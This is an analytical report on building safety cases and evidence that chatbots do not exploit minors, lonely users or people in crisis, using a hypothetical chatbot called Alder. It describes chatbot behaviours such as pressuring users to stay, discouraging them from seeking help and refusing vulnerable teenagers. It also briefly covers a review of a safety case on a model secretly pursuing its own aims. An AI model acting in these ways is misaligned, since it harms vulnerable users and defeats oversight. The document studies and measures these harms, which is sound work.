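Such reports work best for events that are rare, sudden and easy to connect with the product. Someone may file a report when a man with no psychiatric history comes to believe that his chatbot is a god, but probably not when a lonely woman sees her sister a little less each month. The second kind of harm may affect many more people. Regulators can at least use sales or prescriptions to estimate how many people take a medicine, but usually only the deployer knows how many people use a chatbot, how much each person used it, and which version they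 used.

Even reports of harm are scarce, and in October 2025 contributors to Psychiatric Times (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news coverage, but counting its entries would be a mistake because a single entry may stand for 38 patients, one patient or a piece of research. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists the Danish study itself as an incident. The entry's AI-generated summary says the study "found" that chatbots can worsen symptoms, and its explanation says their use has directly led to harm, which is more than the study could establish.

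Coroners can examine a single case much more closely, hearing from relatives and clinicians and reading what a person wrote to a chatbot before dying. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths can also send a formal report to an organisation able to reduce it. Gritt (2025), in *Leo Barber*, sent one to Google after a child's death, which shows that technology companies can receive them. But a coroner may not know what to ask for. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a *Guardian* article, a coroner at an inquest in early 2026 voiced concern about ChatGPT's part in a man's death but felt unable to act because AI was growing so widely.

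An inquest can refute a deployer's claim that it knows of no serious case, but a lack of such findings is weak evidence of safety, since investigators may not have checked the dead person's phone for chatbot conversations. A count of deaths also leaves out people who survived because a chatbot persuaded them to seek help. With hundreds of millions of users, some are certain to come to harm that the chatbot did not cause. If 20 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, 180,000 users of a service with 900 million would have one each year even if the service caused none.

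Drug researchers can study causes without knowing how many people used a product by looking only at those who fell ill and comparing each person with themselves at different times. Suppose that 100 chatbot users were admitted to psychiatric hospitals, and that they used the chatbot heavily in 20% of the weeks studied. If 60 of the admissions came in those weeks and 40 in the rest, the rate of admission during heavy use was (60 / 20) / (40 / 80), or six times as high. Even then, the illness may have come first, since someone in early mania sleeps less and has more time to chat. Researchers would have to check whether heavy use began before the first symptoms.

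Calculating a rate of illness among users requires data on chatbot use and health from people who stayed well, too. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, where possible, link these to records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. This would produce better case histories but would still leave out users who never became patients. A deployer could include them by inviting a random sample of all its users to let an independent body link their accounts to their medical records. That body would hold the linked data so that the company never learned who had been in hospital. It should also publish how many people refused, broken down by age and amount of use, because if heavy users refuse most often, the resulting rate will be too low for the group of greatest concern.

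## Combining the evidence into one argument

No single kind of evidence covers all four readings of "does not exploit", so a deployer has to combine several. Engineers in dangerous industries combine evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers have since written safety cases for cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. Most safety cases for advanced AI concern catastrophes such as cyberattacks, but the same method can organise the evidence about vulnerable users.

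### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with one claim about the system. Its writers divide that claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle each of them, and then explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, an auditor's finding of six harmful replies among 12,000 users in crisis supports a claim about all such users only if she chose the 12,000 at random and could recognise harm. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would break the link between the evidence and the claim. In a good case, the writers list the defeaters and either rule each one out or acknowledge that the risk remains.

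Evidence counts for little if it would have looked the same had the claim been false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, therefore asks whether evidence can discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this is the ratio

P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose the claim is that a chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000, and the counterclaim is that it fails in one in 100. The chance of 90 conversations without a failure is 91% if the claim is true and 40% if the counterclaim is true, so that result favours the claim by only 2.3 to 1. With 900 conversations without a failure, the ratio is about 3,400 to 1. The ratio for having a crisis protocol is close to 1, because California requires careless companies to have one too.

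### A safety case for an invented chatbot

Alder, a hypothetical general chatbot, has 10 million weekly users aged 13 and over. If 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, Alder talks to 15,000 such people a week. A 1% failure rate would mean 150 failures a week, or 7,800 a year. Alder's maker therefore cannot defend a claim that it never exploits anyone.

A claim it could defend has to name the version, the users, the period and the amount of harm it allows. The company might claim that for one year, or until the next update if that comes sooner, version 5 of Alder does not exploit minors, lonely people or people in crisis beyond the limits in four subclaims:

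- **Design:** no training reward, product feature or test for approving new versions favours gaining from users' vulnerability.
- **Conduct:** of the people in a suicidal crisis in a given week, fewer than one in 1,000 receive a harmful reply, meaning one that pressures them to stay, discourages them from seeking human help, or asks for money, data or ratings. Minors and lonely users have separate limits.
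- **Effect:** over six months, Alder's memory, affectionate tone and unprompted messages leave lonely adults and teenagers no worse off than the same chatbot without those features, within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations on loneliness, dependence and sleep.
- **Difference:** when two users make the same request and only one is visibly vulnerable, the rate of harmful replies to the vulnerable user is less than one percentage point higher.

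The conduct limit still allows up to 15 people a week, or 780 a year, to receive a harmful reply. People can debate whether that number is acceptable only after a company publishes it, which few companies would want to do. Missed referrals need a separate limit because the company gains nothing from most of them.

For the design subclaim, the company would give an auditor its reward signals, system prompts, launch metrics and engagement experiments, and let her test the model on the scenarios used to train it. Her main difficulty is that she cannot see what the company left out. Interviewing engineers and comparing the disclosed material with the code that ran the training would reduce this doubt. A single undisclosed reward for longer sessions, or a decision to keep a feature because it held distressed users' attention, would disprove the subclaim.

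The conduct subclaim depends on logs. Clinicians would read the conversations of 12,000 randomly chosen people in crisis. If six or fewer had received a harmful reply, the 95% upper bound on the rate of people receiving one would be under one in 1,000. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.03% would pass this test about 93% of the time. Tests on the live product would cover situations that are rare in the sample.

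The classifier that finds the crises is the weakest part of this argument. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Suppose the classifier finds 12,000 of the week's 15,000 people in crisis, and Alder sends harmful replies to four of those 12,000. Suppose Alder also fails to notice the distress of the other 3,000 and sends harmful replies to 5% of them, or 150 people. The true rate is then about 1%, ten times the limit, but clinicians who read only the flagged conversations would see four cases and pass the chatbot. An auditor who read enough unflagged conversations could refute the subclaim.

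For the effect subclaim, the company needs a randomised trial comparing the chatbot with and without the disputed features, then a panel study to look for harm that develops more slowly. The trial gives the weakest evidence about people who are not in it, such as those in immediate danger and teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents. The subclaim fails if the 95% interval for any main outcome crosses the margin, or if later follow-up shows that people who keep the features do worse by more than the margin.

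Testing the difference subclaim requires matched pairs of messages, one with a sign of vulnerability and one without. If about 1% of replies are harmful in both groups, testers need roughly 2,100 pairs for each kind of vulnerability to show that the gap is below one percentage point. The weakest part of this evidence is the choice of which signs to test, because a gap in the logs for a sign the pairs left out would overturn the result. A chatbot that mistreated all users equally would pass, so this subclaim is useful only alongside the other three.

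### How doubts add up

Alder's case fails if any of its four subclaims fails. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each, and whose doubts are unrelated, can be only 66% sure of all four. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. With four parts, each would require 98.7%. Nobody has evidence that strong about what a chatbot does to lonely teenagers, so anyone making an honest case will have to accept lower confidence or make a weaker claim.

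Combining groups of users raises a different problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a weighted average when each part of an argument covers a separate group or hazard:

overall confidence = sum of (confidence for each group × that group's share of the risk)

Each group is weighted by its share of the risk, not its share of users. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident about ordinary users and 40% confident about people in a suicidal crisis. Weighting by the number of users gives an overall confidence of 94.9%, because so few are in crisis. Weighting by risk gives 67.5% if people in crisis carry half the risk. A company that reports one confidence figure should therefore also publish the weights and the figure for each group.

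### What each kind of evidence can prove alone

The table gives the strongest standard of proof that each kind of evidence can meet on its own, assuming the company does the work well.

| Evidence | Minors | Lonely people | People in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Reasonable precautions | Reasonable precautions | Reasonable precautions |
| Simulated users | Reasonable precautions | No known failure | Reasonable precautions |
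| Live product tests | Reasonable precautions | Reasonable precautions, if test accounts run for weeks | Reasonable precautions |
| Trials | No worse than a stated alternative, for teenagers whose parents consent | No worse than a stated alternative | None, for people in immediate danger |
| Logs | Harmful replies below a stated rate, if the company knows users' ages | No known failure | Harmful replies below a stated rate |
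| Follow-up | No worse than a stated alternative, if a law or product change provides a comparison | No worse than a stated alternative, on the same condition | Serious events below a stated rate, with linked health records |

No single source of evidence can show before release that a chatbot is safe, unless a regulator defines "safe" as no worse on average. A trial could show that a chatbot meets that definition, but not one that covers rare disasters.

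Logs are more useful for studying crises, and trials for studying loneliness. Logs contain thousands of crises but do not record who is lonely, and a person's state of mind is hard to judge from a transcript. In a trial, researchers can recruit lonely people with a questionnaire but must refer anyone in immediate danger to human care. Simulated users are least useful for studying loneliness because their conversations are too short to show dependence growing.

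Nearly all the evidence about minors depends on knowing users' real ages. A 13-year-old who registered as 19 counts as an adult in the logs and will probably not be in the trial. A company that wants to meet any standard for minors therefore also needs evidence of how many children its age checks miss.

### Why several weak sources may add little

A second source of evidence strengthens a case only to the extent that it can be wrong for different reasons than the first. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much a second argument adds, using examples such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To apply the calculation to a chatbot, suppose a test with simulated users justifies 90% confidence in the chatbot if the test's automated judge can recognise manipulation, and there is a 90% chance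 that it can. If the test is worthless when the judge cannot, confidence in the chatbot is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The company then adds a log study of the same quality. In the simplest version of the calculation,

confidence = (1 − a) × (1 − r)

where a is the 10% doubt that remains with a sound judge, and r is the chance that both judges are unsound. If r is 1%, confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, it rises to 85.5%. If the company uses the same judge in both studies, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%. More conversations cannot solve this. Even if the company ran so many that a fell to zero, confidence would stop at 90%, because the doubt about the judge would remain.

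Using judges from several companies adds less evidence than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The design effect formula implies that the three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models carried about as much as 3.5 independent judges.

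Kohli (2026) found much the same in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were worth about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time on the main dataset, while independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Neither study used conversations with people in distress, where judges' mistakes may overlap more or less. A company can measure this overlap by having clinicians label a few hundred such conversations and checking how often its judges get the same ones wrong.

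Judges can also share a mistaken definition of safety. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety experts who reviewed chatbot replies warned that a refusal can leave a young person in a vulnerable situation without any response. If the simulated tests, the live tests and the log classifier all score refusals as safe, a chatbot that turns away vulnerable teenagers will pass all three checks.

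Missing users can mislead several studies at once, just as a bad judge can. Trials, panel studies and donated chats all need consent. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's teenage users hide it from their parents and so take part in none of these, and that the chatbot harms one in five of them. All three studies can then find no harm, even though the chatbot harms 1% of its teenage users. The logs include these teenagers, so adding a log study would help more than adding a fourth study that needs consent.

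A perfect result can reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a second argument that cut the doubt about a system to a third, but also found cases in which an entirely favourable second argument left less confidence than the first alone. For example, if everyone expects about ten harmful replies in 10,000 conversations and the judge flags none, the judge has probably failed, because a working judge would produce that result less than once in 20,000 attempts. Testers can check by adding known harmful replies to each study and counting how many the judge catches.

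### What to fix in advance

Before collecting any data, Alder's maker should file with the regulator its thresholds, its definitions of harm and a list of every planned study. It should also keep a working copy of the version without the disputed features, so that it can compare every new version with the same baseline.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), examined Google DeepMind's published safety case, which argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They also found that DeepMind's tests were less independent of one another than one would expect from their number.

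That review took six people about one day a week for three months, or four person-months for a single round. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not hold. They advise future reviewers to work out how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's account, so that the developer's assumptions do not limit their thinking. A team for Alder should include clinicians, a statistician and people who have been vulnerable users. The regulator should choose the team's members and pass on the company's payment to them, so that they do not lose their next contract over a harsh report.

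Withdrawal needs a trigger that the company cannot change after a bad week. Suppose clinicians continue to read the conversations of 3,000 people in crisis each week. If the chatbot gave harmful replies to one person in 1,000, which is the limit, they would find three cases in an average week. If eight or more cases in a week triggered an investigation, a chatbot at the limit would cause a false alarm about once in 84 weeks. A chatbot at twice the limit would have a 69% chance of triggering an investigation within four weeks, and one that gave harmful replies to 1% of people in crisis would almost certainly trigger an investigation in the first week.

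Some events, such as a death after the chatbot discouraged the person from seeking help, should trigger an outside investigation even if they happen only once. If the investigation confirms a problem, the company should return to the last version that passed or switch off the feature responsible, because shutting down the whole service overnight could hurt users who depend on it. Someone outside the product team should have the power to order the change.

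Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should keep revising a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. This is demanding for a chatbot. If Alder's maker gives a new model to 5% of its users, the model will see about 750 people in crisis a week and take 16 weeks to reach 12,000. A company that replaces its model every three months would replace each one before reaching that number. Giving the new model to half of all users would cut the wait to under two weeks, but would expose ten times as many people to any new fault.

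Renewal therefore has to happen in stages. The company can repeat its tests with simulated users and on the live product before any release, and should withhold the update if either set of tests shows a clear rise in failures. Until the logs are large enough, it should claim only that it has taken reasonable precautions with the new version. The trial result can carry over if an auditor finds that the relationship features and the chatbot's conduct have barely changed. If the new model is noticeably warmer or remembers much more, the company needs a new trial.

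### Does a safety case invite selective evidence?

People who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A chatbot company could easily assume the same about its product because it has millions of users and few complaints.

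Safety engineers take this objection seriously. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias may be impossible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. That advice is sound but hard to follow for a company that wants to release a product.

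Registering studies in advance guards against the crudest kind of selection, in which a company publishes only its best result. If a harmful chatbot has a 5% chance of passing any one study, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. When all ten are on a public list, readers can ask about the other nine. Counter-cases address subtler selection, provided their writers can see the same records as the company. A company that publishes scattered test results without a safety case can be just as selective, and readers have no list of claims to check for gaps.

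Outside review is not a guarantee either. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and the inquiry held QinetiQ partly responsible for the failure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer danger, which is that language models can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. Reviewers should therefore question the executive who signs the case. If she cannot explain what would make her withdraw the product, the document is no evidence that the company controls the risk.

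### Would the cost shut out small deployers?

Safety arguments can take a lot of work. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a Paris railway system whose roughly 20,000 lines of safety-critical code took 100 person-years of safety work. Alder's weekly review would take less. Reviewing 3,000 people at ten minutes each takes 500 hours a week, the work of about 13 full-time clinicians. A company with 10 million weekly users can probably afford that.

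A company with 20,000 weekly users would see about 30 people in a suicidal crisis each week, so it would need almost eight years to collect 12,000. Spending more money would not shorten that time. The company could not honestly include Alder's conduct subclaim in a safety case for its product, so a law requiring that subclaim would in effect ban the product.

Small companies could use much of the evidence from large developers, since most build on a large developer's model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently provide. A regulator could require one, but it would hold only under stated conditions. A small company's system prompt can make a safe model unsafe, so the company would still have to test its own additions. The company would also need to know when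 the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that a provider may update a model without telling the companies that rely on it, which leaves them with evidence about a system they no longer run. Several small companies with similar products could also share a trial.

The evidence required can also vary with the risk. Aircraft software standards, for example, have five levels of rigour. A homework helper with no memory or persona needs less evidence than a companion that says it misses its user. But risk depends on more than the number of users. A companion app with 20,000 lonely teenagers may do more harm than a spreadsheet assistant with a million users, and exempting the app because it is small would leave those teenagers with the least protection. If the app's maker cannot afford even a shared trial, the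 maker can leave out the features in question or offer them only to adults.
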